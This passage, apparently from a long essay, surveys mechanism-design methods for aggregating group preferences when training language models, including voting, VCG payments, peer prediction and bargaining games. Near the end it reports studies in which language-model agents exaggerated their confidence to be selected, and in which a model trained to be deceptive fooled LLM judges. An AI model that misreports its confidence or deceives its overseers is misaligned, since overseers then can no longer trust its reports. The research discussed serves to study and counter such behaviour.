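A second theorem limits how far average welfare falls short of the best possible. The bound is the sum of two terms, roughly

√(d/k) and k × √(d/n)

if one leaves out constants, logarithms and the coverage of the best policy. The first term arises because the method follows the median labeler, while average welfare depends on the mean. It shrinks with more labelers, on the assumption that their weights are independent draws from one population. The second is estimation error, which grows with k. Going from 10 labelers to 100 cuts the first term by about two thirds, but keeping the second from rising requires a hundred times as many comparisons from each labeler, and so a thousand times as many in total.

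The first term is not reassuring when there are only a few organized groups. Suppose one group strongly dislikes referrals, with a weight of −10, and two groups like them slightly, each with a weight of 0.1. The median weight is 0.1, so the assistant refers everyone it can. When the weights are known and the features are independent, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature, with the feature set to the extreme that the majority prefers.

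With only two groups, the median is normally the average of their reports, so patients who report −2 on referrals can overrule doctors who honestly report 1. The proof requires a median that one labeler can't move across zero by exaggerating. This takes an odd number of labelers or a fixed convention, such as always using the lower of the two middle values. With two groups, that convention would raise a feature only if both wanted it raised. A group can also gain influence over a median by registering several times, because three copies of one group outvote two other groups.

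The independence assumption is the hardest to satisfy. When an answer's length is fixed, using more words on one thing leaves fewer for another. Suppose the only possible answers are the earlier balanced and blunt ones, which score (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0) on plainness and referral. Three groups have the following weights.

| Group | Weight on plainness | Weight on referral | Value of balanced answer | Value of blunt answer |
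|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Doctors | 0.3 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.225 |
| Insurer | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The median weights are 0.3 on plainness and 0.2 on referral. With these weights, the balanced answer scores 0.25 and the blunt one scores 0.225, so the balanced answer wins. If the patients claim not to care about referrals, the median weight on referral falls to 0 and the blunt answer wins. The patients' payoff then rises from 0.60 to 0.75, and the doctors lose almost two thirds of theirs. More comparisons would not help, since the weights in this example are known exactly.

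### Voting on one question at a time

*Algorithmic Impact* avoids the need for independent features by treating each prompt separately. Participants say which of two answers they prefer for each prompt. The developer can then choose between the answers using any procedure in which an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely and a unanimous vote always wins. The paper proves that all such procedures are strategyproof, as long as a participant's total utility is the sum of their utilities from individual prompts. This is because a vote on one prompt does not affect the others, and voting for the answer a participant likes less can only make that answer more likely.

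Majority voting is one such procedure. Another is to follow a randomly chosen participant on each prompt, which gives everyone the same average payoffs as letting one random participant choose the whole policy. The developer must fix each participant's chance of selection before seeing the reports. The developer does not need to run a lottery, because it can train a single model to give each answer about as often as the lottery would.

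Reports of this kind contain no utilities, fallbacks or claims about which topics matter most, so groups can't lie about them. Ordinary RLHF is close to the random-participant procedure, because a model trained on pooled labels answers, on average, as if it picked a random labeler and followed that person's label, mistakes included. Labelers can therefore still gain influence by being more consistent. Once everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, the labels are votes and labelers have nothing further to gain. A developer might as well ask for one considered vote per prompt and tell people that consistency is welcome.

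Coordinated groups are less of a threat than under the bargaining rules, since an association that instructs its annotators can't do better than have each one vote for the answer it prefers. But this protection depends on limiting the ballot to two answers. In the symptom example, a vote between diagnosis and referral leaves out the description that both groups would accept. If all three are on the ballot, the impossibility theorems apply again.

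The main drawback is that a vote doesn't show how much anyone cares. In its tests on human choices, the paper estimated each participant's preferences and compared the random-participant procedure with the policy that maximizes total welfare. It again measured welfare as the improvement over answering at random.

| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
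| Language model answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

Part of the loss comes from the lottery itself. If people feel equally strongly and split 80 to 20 on every prompt, a majority vote beats a coin toss by 0.6 per person, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Following a random participant beats the coin toss by only 0.36, because it sides with the minority a fifth of the time. But when the models chose their answers nearly deterministically, payoffs varied less between people under the lottery than under the other methods.

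These figures may overstate what a developer loses by choosing a rule that encourages honesty. The benchmark is a policy that the developer could find only if people reported the strength of their preferences truthfully, and they might not do so under a rule that rewards exaggeration. The datasets are also uneven, and the food donation figure rests on 19 people with 45 choices each. The paper notes that its datasets lack the pattern that makes a random dictatorship perform worst, in which a minority with strong preferences faces a lukewarm majority. That pattern seems more likely with advocacy groups than with a general pool of annotators.

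The earlier example shows this loss for two groups, patients who care equally about diet and medication questions and doctors who put nine tenths of their weight on medication. Every vote is a tie, and a coin toss gives each group 0.5 on average. With honest reports, the Nash rule gives diet to the patients and medication to the doctors, which raises the doctors' payoff to 0.9 and leaves the patients' at 0.5. Voting one question at a time rules out this trade because it decides each question without comparing it with the other.

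### Rationing claims of strong preference

A developer can recover some of this information by letting groups say that they care strongly about a question, but only a limited number of times. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) developed the general form of this idea in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*. Every group would claim to care strongly about a single decision, but a group that faces two decisions and can make that claim only once has to say which one it cares about more.

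Suppose the patients and doctors want opposite answers to two questions. Winning the first is worth 2 to the patients and winning the second is worth 1. Each group marks one question as important. If only one group marks a question, that group wins it. Otherwise, a coin toss decides. The patients think the doctors are equally likely to mark either question.

If the patients mark the first question, which is worth 2 to them, they win it whenever the doctors mark the second, which happens half the time. The other half of the time both sides mark the first question, a coin toss decides each question, and the patients get 1.5 on average. Honesty is therefore worth 1.75, compared with 1.25 for marking the second question and 1.5 for separate votes with ties. A mark raises the chance of winning a disputed question by one half, whatever the other side does, so each side does best to mark the question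 it values more.

The general version works with any number of linked decisions and any finite list of possible preferences. Jackson and Sonnenschein give an example in which a party's value for each decision is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the sign shows which option the party prefers. Each party must report each value on exactly a quarter of the decisions, and the mechanism applies the desired rule as if the reports were true.

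A group trying to be honest will sometimes have to misstate its preferences to stay within the budget. The average share of questions it has to misstate is easy to compute if each question is equally likely to matter a lot or a little and the group must mark exactly half of them as mattering a lot.

| Linked questions | Share a group must misstate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 100 | 4% |
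| 1,000 | 1.3% |

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of decisions grows, there is an equilibrium in which everyone is as truthful as the budget permits, and the results approach those the desired rule would produce from honest reports. All other equilibria approach the same payoffs. A party that is as truthful as possible also gets nearly its intended payoff no matter what the others do, and the most any coalition could gain by deviating approaches zero. A correction by Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, loosened one bound in the definition of approximate truthfulness, but the share of false reports still approaches zero.

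The result even avoids most of the inefficiency that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem identifies in trade with private values. When a buyer and a seller have many similar items to trade, and each must report every possible valuation on a fixed share of them, nearly all the worthwhile trades take place. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined version for this case in which the remaining losses shrink exponentially with the number of items. Some loss still remains with any finite number of decisions. Hortala-Vallve (2007), in *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions*, shows that linked votes can never be fully efficient from the standpoint of people who don't yet know their preferences.

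A developer may be unable to meet the theorem's conditions, even for an assistant that answers millions of questions. To set the budget, the developer must know how often each group has each preference. Preferences must also be independent from one question to the next. If the patients' association wants directness because of a general view about autonomy, it will care strongly about either most questions or few, and a thousand questions then provide little more information than one.

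The desired rule must also be efficient on average, judged before any group knows its own preferences. A rule that adds up how strongly groups say they feel meets this condition, but the Nash rule doesn't if the developer applies it to each question separately. When two groups want opposite answers and losing is as bad as no agreement, the Nash rule picks the winner by coin toss, however strongly each side feels. Both groups would do better on average if the side that cared more won.

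Independence between the groups matters too, because a group that knows what the others want can make its claims where they will have the most effect. If the patients in the two-question example learn that the doctors agree with them about the first question, they will win it without marking it. Marking it anyway gives them 2.25 on average, while marking the second question gives them 2.75. They would therefore claim to care more about the second question, which is the same lie as understating their interest in diet questions that nobody else wanted.

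Simpler schemes let each side divide a fixed number of points among the issues, and the side with more points on an issue wins it. These schemes don't require knowing how often each preference occurs, but a side can gain more from this kind of lie. Suppose the patients' true concerns are 60% diet, 30% medication and 10% exercise, and the doctors' are 10%, 70% and 20%. If both allocate 100 points honestly, the patients win only diet, for a payoff of 0.60. If the patients know the doctors' allocation, they can put 15 points on diet, 71 on medication and 14 on exercise. They then win diet and medication, for a payoff of 0.90, while the doctors' payoff falls from 0.90 to 0.20.

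Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer (2010), in *A simple mechanism for resolving conflict*, tested such a scheme in the laboratory with pairs of people who had opposed preferences on several issues. Over time, honest allocations became less common and equilibrium play more common, so people did learn to misreport. Yet welfare came close to the theoretical prediction even when play was far from equilibrium. *An Experimental Comparison Between Free Negotiation and a Multi-issue Point Mechanism* compared a similar scheme with unrestricted negotiation. The two produced similar welfare, but people agreed faster with points, and negotiation did worst when the conflict was sharpest.

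This is probably the most encouraging evidence for any of the designs, because the scheme worked reasonably well even though people tried to game it. However, those people were individuals playing for themselves. Two professional associations would have more time to study each other, and the published position papers of a doctors' association may already give the patients a good idea of how it will allocate its points.

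### Withholding part of the benefit

The last approach lets groups report any strength of preference, but reduces each group's utility according to its influence on the outcome. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2013), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, designed it for dividing goods without money. Their mechanism first finds the Nash solution with all fallbacks set to zero, then gives each party only a fraction of its share and discards the rest. Party i's fraction is the product of the other parties' utilities at the Nash solution, divided by what that product would be if party i were absent. The more a party's presence reduces the others' utilities, the smaller the fraction it keeps.

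With the same weights as before, the Nash solution gives diet to the patients, who value it at 0.5, and medication to the doctors, who value it at 0.9. Without the patients, the doctors would have received a value of 1, so the patients keep 0.9 of their share, which is worth 0.45 to them.

Now suppose the patients claim that diet makes up only a fifth of their concern. The Nash solution adds 37.5% of the medication questions to their share, which raises its true value from 0.50 to 0.69. But the doctors' utility is now 0.56, so the patients keep only 56% of the larger share, and their payoff falls to 0.39. Cole and colleagues prove that no party can gain by lying, provided that doubling everything a party receives doubles its utility. They also prove that every party keeps at least 1/e (about 37%) of its payoff under the Nash solution, however many parties there are, and at least half when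 there are two.

Honest reporting can still leave groups worse off. In this example the doctors keep only half of their 0.9, so each group gets 0.45, while a random dictatorship would give each of them 0.5.

For a shared assistant, the larger difficulty is discarding one group's benefit without affecting the other's. A developer dividing computing time could leave some of the patients' hours unused, and the doctors would neither gain nor lose. But a shared assistant follows the same policy for both associations, so making that policy worse for the patients usually changes it for the doctors too.

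Suppose the developer instead switches the assistant off for everyone part of the time, and multiplies the two groups' fractions to set the share of time it stays on. With honest reports, it runs 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the time, and the patients get 0.225. If the patients claim to care only about diet, they appear perfectly satisfied with their share, so the doctors seem to have taken nothing from them. The doctors' fraction then rises from 0.5 to 1, the assistant runs 90% of the time, and the patients get 0.45. The patients therefore gain by lying, although the penalty was meant to make honest reporting their best option.

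The developer could target the penalty at the association's members by denying them access a tenth of the time. This would reduce the patients' payoff by exactly a tenth if they cared only about their own conversations and the doctors didn't care what patients heard. But if neither group cared about the other's conversations, giving each group its own assistant would have settled the dispute.

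## Payments, cross-checks and staged procedures that reward honest reports

A developer could instead charge a group money, which doesn't change the shared policy for anyone else. Under at least some payment rules, groups do best by honestly reporting how strongly they feel about the policy.

### Charging each group for what it costs the others

A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, named after three economists, charges each group for the loss its report imposes on the others. The developer chooses the policy with the highest total reported value and charges group i

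(the others' best total if i were absent) − (the others' total under the chosen policy)

The earlier choice between balanced and blunt answers can be valued in money. Balanced answers are worth $50,000 to each association. Blunt answers are worth $75,000 to the patients' association and nothing to the doctors' association.

| Patients' report | Policy | Patients pay | Patients' payoff | Doctors pay | Doctors' payoff |
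|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Balanced | $0 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Balanced answers worth nothing | Blunt | $50,000 | $25,000 | $0 | $0 |

With honest reports, the doctors pay $25,000 because the patients would have had blunt answers without the doctors. The patients pay nothing because the doctors would have chosen balanced answers anyway. Without payments, the lie in the second row made the patients better off. It still gets them blunt answers, but they now have to pay the $50,000 that the doctors lose.

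After paying, a group is left with its own true value for the policy plus the others' reported value, minus an amount its own report can't change. It therefore wants the policy for which its true value plus the others' reported value is highest, and an honest report leads the developer to choose that policy, whatever the others report.

The developer has to keep the payments or give them to someone outside the bargain. If the doctors' $25,000 went to the patients, the patients could claim that blunt answers were worth $99,000 to them, which would raise the doctors' payment to $49,000 without changing the policy.

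The guarantee that honesty is best also holds only for a group acting alone. Suppose the patients register as two associations, and each claims that blunt answers are worth $100,000 to it and balanced ones nothing. Blunt answers would still win if either association dropped out, so neither changes the outcome or pays anything.

### Payments for training and for single replies

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to groups that share the cost of fine-tuning one model, such as hospitals with different specialties. Each group reports its rewards and number of members. The developer then maximizes the sum of the groups' average rewards, weighted by membership, minus a penalty for drifting from the initial model.

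They prove that without payments, a group can nearly always gain by lying under this rule. They assume that the trained model still gives every response some probability, including the one the group likes least. If the group places a positive value on that response, it can report a lower value, which shifts probability toward responses it prefers. Unless the group likes all responses equally, some lie of this kind gives it a better result than honesty, whatever the other groups report.

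An ordinary VCG payment does not account for the drift penalty. Sun and colleagues include the penalty by treating it, in effect, as the preferences of one more participant whose report is already known. Each group then does best by reporting both its rewards and its membership honestly, and no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it.

Computing these payments takes a lot of computation because the developer must train a model without each group to find out what the others would have had. Ten groups therefore require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead use checkpoints saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee, or stop each extra run early, which preserves the guarantee but can make some payments negative. If noise makes the developer's version of each reward off by at most ε, a group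 can gain at most 2ε per member by misreporting its rewards.

In tests with Llama-2 7B, a small language model, one simulated group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. A group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating how much it disagreed with the other group. But the payment it owed rose with the exaggeration, and honesty gave the highest net payoff in every case. The researchers calculated these payoffs for two simple kinds of lie, so the tests do not show how real groups would respond to such payments.

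Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, object that VCG requires computing the exact best policy, which is impractical for a language model. If the developer finds only a good policy, a group may gain from a false report that happens to steer the search toward a better one.

MOSAIC deals with one reply at a time. A model writes several candidate replies, and the system draws one at random. A reply is more likely to be drawn if advertisers value it more or if the platform's reference model would be more likely to write it. Payments follow a formula Rochet published in 1987, under which advertisers do best on average by reporting their values honestly, however few candidates there are.

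Suppose an advertiser values the first of two candidate replies at 1 and the second at 0. If it doesn't take part, the replies are equally likely and its expected value is 0.50. At the setting used in the experiments, an honest report raises the first reply's chance to 73%, and the advertiser pays 0.11, which leaves it with 0.62. If it claims a value of 2 for the first reply, the chance rises to 88%, but the payment rises to 0.33, which leaves it with 0.55.

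In 1,250 runs with two advertisers each, using 20 candidates nearly matched an estimate of the best possible result. Soumalias and colleagues note that the reply can still harm an advertiser who stays out. A shared policy can likewise harm a group that stays out but has to live with it. They add that Bergemann and colleagues later studied a more general setting, in which bidders also have private information that could improve the reply.

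In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask each labeler for a probability distribution over the possible answers instead of a single choice. In their model, a labeler wants the combined distribution to be close to her own, which isn't quite the same as wanting a particular policy, and she also cares about what she has to pay. They design the payments so that honest reporting is best for each labeler and the combined distribution maximizes social welfare.

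### Why payments suit a sum and not a Nash product

All these schemes maximize a sum. Kevin Roberts showed why in *The Characterization of Implementable Choice Rules* (1979). Suppose a rule picks one of at least three policies, each of which can win, and a group could place any money value on any policy. If payments make honesty always the best report, the rule must choose the policy x that maximizes

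w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x) + c(x)

Here vᵢ(x) is group i's value for policy x. The weights w and the bonuses c(x) are fixed before anyone reports. The drift penalty is a negative bonus. A product of gains doesn't have this form.

A small example shows the problem with the Nash rule. Suppose plain answers are worth $10,000 to the doctors and cautious answers are worth $20,000. Both groups get nothing if they fail to agree. The policy can mix the two styles.

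| Patients' value for plain answers | Patients' value for cautious answers | Difference | Share of plain answers under the Nash rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 25% |

Patients in the second row would pay more for plain answers, but they get fewer of them. To keep both kinds of patients honest, the developer would have to charge for the larger share. The extra 50 percentage points are worth 1 to patients in the first row, so the price can't exceed 1, or they would claim the second set of values. The same points are worth 2 to patients in the second row, so the price must be at least 2, or they would claim the first set. No price meets both conditions, because the Nash rule responds to the ratio between a group's values, while the group's willingness to pay depends on the difference.

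The contradiction disappears if the developer knows that every group's favorite policy is worth the same amount of money. The patients' values would then be 1 and 0.33 in the first row and 1 and 0.6 in the second, and any price between 0.2 and 0.33 would work. Sun and colleagues use a similar normalization, so Roberts's theorem doesn't strictly apply to their setting. They say their own payment can't support a Nash product or MaxMin-RLHF, because neither objective splits into a separate term for each group. There is a general test for whether any payment could support a given rule, but they say it is complex to check.

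Letting groups pay each other freely also changes the bargain itself. Each extra dollar for one group costs the other a dollar, so the frontier is straight. All three bargaining rules then choose the policy with the highest total value, as VCG does, and use money to divide the gain equally. In the first example, each association would get $50,000 from balanced answers and neither would pay. VCG would choose the same policy but without the equal division, leaving the doctors with only $25,000.

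### Whether richer groups can buy the policy

One objection to payments is that they measure how much a group cares by what it can afford. Suppose the two associations care roughly equally, but the doctors have ten times as much money. The doctors might offer $80,000 for their preferred style and the patients $10,000 for theirs. VCG would then choose the doctors' style and charge them $10,000.

The developer can respond with the weights in Roberts's formula. If each of the patients' dollars counts ten times, their $10,000 offer counts as $100,000 and they win. They pay the doctors' $80,000 divided by ten, or $8,000, and honesty is still best for both groups. But the developer must set the weights without relying on what the groups say about their finances, because a group would gain by claiming to be poor.

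Giving every group the same budget of points would also remove the advantage of wealth, but it would break the guarantee, which assumes that a group values whatever it saves. Leftover points are worth nothing, so a group might as well spend them all.

The objection matters less in the settings researchers had in mind when they designed these schemes. Advertisers expect to pay for influence, and departments of one company can share a training bill without much concern about who is richer. Soumalias and colleagues recommend their mechanism only where charging money is reasonable, and a health service may well decide that it is unreasonable to sell influence over medical advice.

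### Giving accurate reporters more weight

A developer can also pay in influence instead of money. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a scheme that repeats four steps:

1. Each labeler states the probability that one answer is better than another.
2. The system takes a weighted average of these probabilities and trains the model on it.
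3. It releases the model and observes which answer customers actually prefer, recorded as 1 or 0.
4. It multiplies each labeler's weight by 1 − α × (the labeler's average squared error), where α sets how quickly weights change.

A labeler who believes that customers will prefer the first answer with probability 0.7 expects a squared error of 0.21 if she reports 0.7, and 0.30 if she exaggerates and reports 1. With five labelers and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.12, and an honest labeler with this belief would end up with roughly three times the weight of one who always exaggerated.

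Hao and Duan prove that honesty maximizes a labeler's total expected weight. They also show that the system's average shortfall in accuracy per round, relative to the best single labeler, approaches zero as the rounds continue, which it doesn't under plain averaging.

In this scheme, "truthful" means reporting one's belief about what customers will prefer. The model uses the same number for a labeler's own preference and for that belief, so it cannot represent a labeler who understands the customers but disagrees with them, as the doctors' association might. Suppose customers prefer the more cautious answer 30% of the time, but the doctors think it is better 90% of the time and say so. Their expected squared error is 0.57, and after 100 rounds they would have about a ninetieth of the weight of a labeler who predicted 30%. The scheme treats a lasting difference in values as inaccuracy. The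 doctors could keep their weight by predicting customers' choices, but then the training data would contain nothing about what the doctors want.

The result also depends on labelers wanting weight for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume instead that labelers care about the final policy, which they consider more realistic. Such labelers might report accurately for 99 rounds to build up weight, then exaggerate in the last round, when they have no future weight to lose.

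Hao and Duan find that taking the median report doesn't encourage honesty, which seems to contradict the earlier case for medians. This difference in motives explains that result too. Their labelers want their own report to be chosen, so they all move to the same number. Labelers who care only about how close the result is to their own favorite have no such reason to move.

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, apply the scheme to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a road was congested between 5:20 and 5:40 p.m. The platform can check the reports later, for example against data from nearly 40,000 sensors under California's roads. They extend the proof to rounds in which only one worker reports and show that the method tolerates limited error in the checks. A driver who is consistently wrong about traffic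 should lose influence, so the scheme suits these questions much better than disputes about how cautious an assistant should be, which can't be settled by measurement.

Ordinary quality control can make the same mistake about values. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate how attentive users are when they compare answers from two models. If a share p of the population would prefer the first model's answer, they assume that a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

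1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

where η runs from 0 to 1. They then keep only the labels of attentive users. If 70% of people prefer the first model, a doctor who carefully chooses its answer half the time, because the other model is more cautious, gets the same score of 0 as someone clicking at random. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when their typical preferences between the models differ, which might help here. Without that, a group that wanted its labels to count would have a reason to agree with the majority more often than it really does.

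### Checking reports against other reports

Peer prediction needs no later evidence about who was right. It scores a report by how much it helps predict what other people report. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use it to evaluate and train language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of a second participant's answer before and after seeing the first participant's. The first participant's score is

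log P(second answer, given the first) − log P(second answer)

averaged over the other participants and the experts.

Suppose the expert thinks another participant is equally likely to say yes or no, and knows that honest participants agree 80% of the time. If the first participant says yes, the expert raises the probability that the second will also say yes from 50% to 80%. The first participant earns 0.47 if the second says yes and loses 0.92 otherwise. When the second participant is honest, the first earns 0.19 on average by answering honestly and loses 0.64 on average by reversing the answer.

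The score rewards informative answers, whether or not they agree with other people's. If the expert knows that doctors tend to disagree with patients, a doctor's answer can help predict a patient's, so the doctor need not lose points for having different values. This is an advantage over the weighting schemes.

Qiu and colleagues restate a known theorem for the case where everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related. If participants and experts receive their scores as payoffs, it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff. Honesty is then the best strategy for each person if everyone else is honest, but it may not be if others lie. A second theorem allows different starting beliefs, provided there are many participants and experts drawn from the same varied population.

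In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues used peer prediction to train an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert model had only 0.135 billion parameters. In a separate evaluation, language models acting as judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100 times.

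The guarantee fits this use because the score is the reward that training maximizes. Groups that supply preference data care about the resulting policy as well as their score. In the yes-or-no example, reversing an answer loses 0.83 points. Suppose the developer pays $10 a point, and the patients must reverse 1,000 of their answers to make the AI blunt instead of balanced. The lie costs them $8,300, but if a blunt AI is worth $25,000 more to them, they still gain by lying. The developer could pay more per point, but to set the right amount it would need to know how much the patients value the policy.

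Two associations also don't resemble a large pool of independent participants. If the patients' association tells its annotators to always mark the more plainly worded answer, their labels may predict one another better than honest labels would.

### When a score competes with being selected

An experiment published in October 2026 shows how a score can fail when a report also affects a decision, though the reports were of confidence rather than preferences. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language-model agents look for material relevant to each of 200 web queries. Each agent stated how confident it was that its material was relevant, and a coordinator selected the two most confident agents.

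The researchers fixed each agent's material, evidence and initial confidence, then asked for its confidence again under different stated payoffs. When the agents benefited from being selected, they stated confidence 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than under a neutral request. Of the agents that could get past the selection cutoff by exaggerating, 95.8% did.

The researchers then added a proper scoring rule, which gives an agent its highest expected score for stating its true confidence. The increase fell to 0.070, but 51.6% of those agents still got past the cutoff. If an agent needs to exaggerate by d to be selected, its expected loss in score is proportional to d², while the benefit of selection doesn't shrink with d. For example, if the benefit is 0.05 and the loss is d², an agent that exaggerates by 0.2 loses 0.04 and still comes out ahead. An agent close enough to the cutoff will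 therefore gain by exaggerating, no matter how heavily the developer weights the score.

In another test, the agents could use a tool that showed the expected payoff of each possible report. Under the scoring rule alone, their reports were off by 0.325 on average, compared with 0.225 without the tool, so seeing the incentives more clearly seems to have made the misreporting worse. When the researchers also subtracted the benefit of selection from the payoff, the average error fell to 0.007. In a version that added a VCG-style charge, it was 0.014.

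This remedy works because the platform sets the benefit of being selected and knows its size. Zhou and colleagues say their guarantees do not cover benefits from outside the platform or agents that collude. With a shared assistant, the benefit to subtract is each group's gain from the policy, which is what the developer was trying to find out.

### Games that reach a bargaining solution in stages

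In a staged game, the developer sets rules for making and answering proposals instead of asking the groups for their utility functions. Groups that know each other's preferences then reach the bargaining solution by pursuing their own interests. In the earlier case where a caution setting t is worth √t to the doctors and 1 − t to the patients, the Kalai–Smorodinsky setting is 0.38 and the Nash setting is 0.33.

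Hervé Moulin designed a game for the first of these in *Implementing the Kalai–Smorodinsky Bargaining Solution* (1984). For two groups, it works in outline like this:

1. Each group bids a number between 0 and 1. The higher bidder becomes the proposer, and its bid is p.
2. The proposer names a policy.
3. The other group accepts it or refuses.
4. After a refusal, the group that refused makes a final take-it-or-leave-it offer with probability p. Otherwise the talks end with no agreement.

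The refusing group would get its ideal payoff from a final offer, so refusing is worth p times that payoff, and the proposer has to offer at least that much. A high bid wins the right to propose but also requires the winner to offer the other group more.

If both groups bid 0.5 and the patients win the tie, they can offer a setting of 0.25, which is worth 0.5 to the doctors. The doctors would do better by bidding 0.51 and proposing a setting of 0.49, which is worth 0.70 to them. But if the doctors bid 0.8, they have to offer a setting of 0.2, which is worth 0.45 to them. The bids settle at 0.62, where each group does equally well by proposing or responding. Each group then gets 62% of its ideal payoff, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

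J. V. Howard did the same for the Nash solution in *A Social Choice Rule and Its Implementation in Perfect Equilibrium* (1992). A standard textbook version has four steps:

1. The doctors name a setting y.
2. The patients reply with a setting x and a probability p.
3. With probability 1 − p, the talks end with no agreement.
4. Otherwise the doctors choose between x for certain and a lottery that gives y with probability p and no agreement otherwise.

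The doctors accept x only if it is worth at least p times as much to them as y. So if they have named a high setting, the largest p the patients can use is the doctors' utility from x divided by their utility from y. The patients' average payoff is p times their own utility from x. At the largest p, this equals the Nash product at x divided by the doctors' utility from y, which the doctors have already fixed, so the patients do best by choosing the x that maximizes the Nash product.

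If the doctors name 0.33, the patients agree with certainty and the doctors get 0.58. If they name 0.5, the patients reply with 0.33 and a probability of 0.82, so the doctors' average payoff falls to 0.47. If they name 0.25, the patients accept at once and the doctors get 0.50. The doctors therefore do best by naming 0.33, the Nash solution.

The developer doesn't need to know anyone's preferences in either game, but the groups need to know each other's in detail, including attitudes to risk. If the doctors wrongly thought the patients were as risk-averse as themselves, they would expect the Nash setting to be 0.5 and name it, and the patients' reply would create an 18% chance of no agreement. The game works only if the developer honors a result of no agreement.

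Groups that supply training data rarely know this much. An association may have hundreds of annotators who disagree with one another, and their comparison labels don't show how they feel about gambles. A group may not know how much it would like a policy until someone trains a model to follow it. Myerson's approach doesn't require groups to know each other's preferences, but the developer has to know more.

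The games also give groups a reason to mislead each other before play begins. As with the Nash formula, a group can gain by understating its risk aversion, but here it has to deceive the other group instead of the developer. If the patients are as risk-averse as the doctors but convince the doctors that they are less so, the doctors will name 0.33 instead of 0.5, and the patients will accept it.
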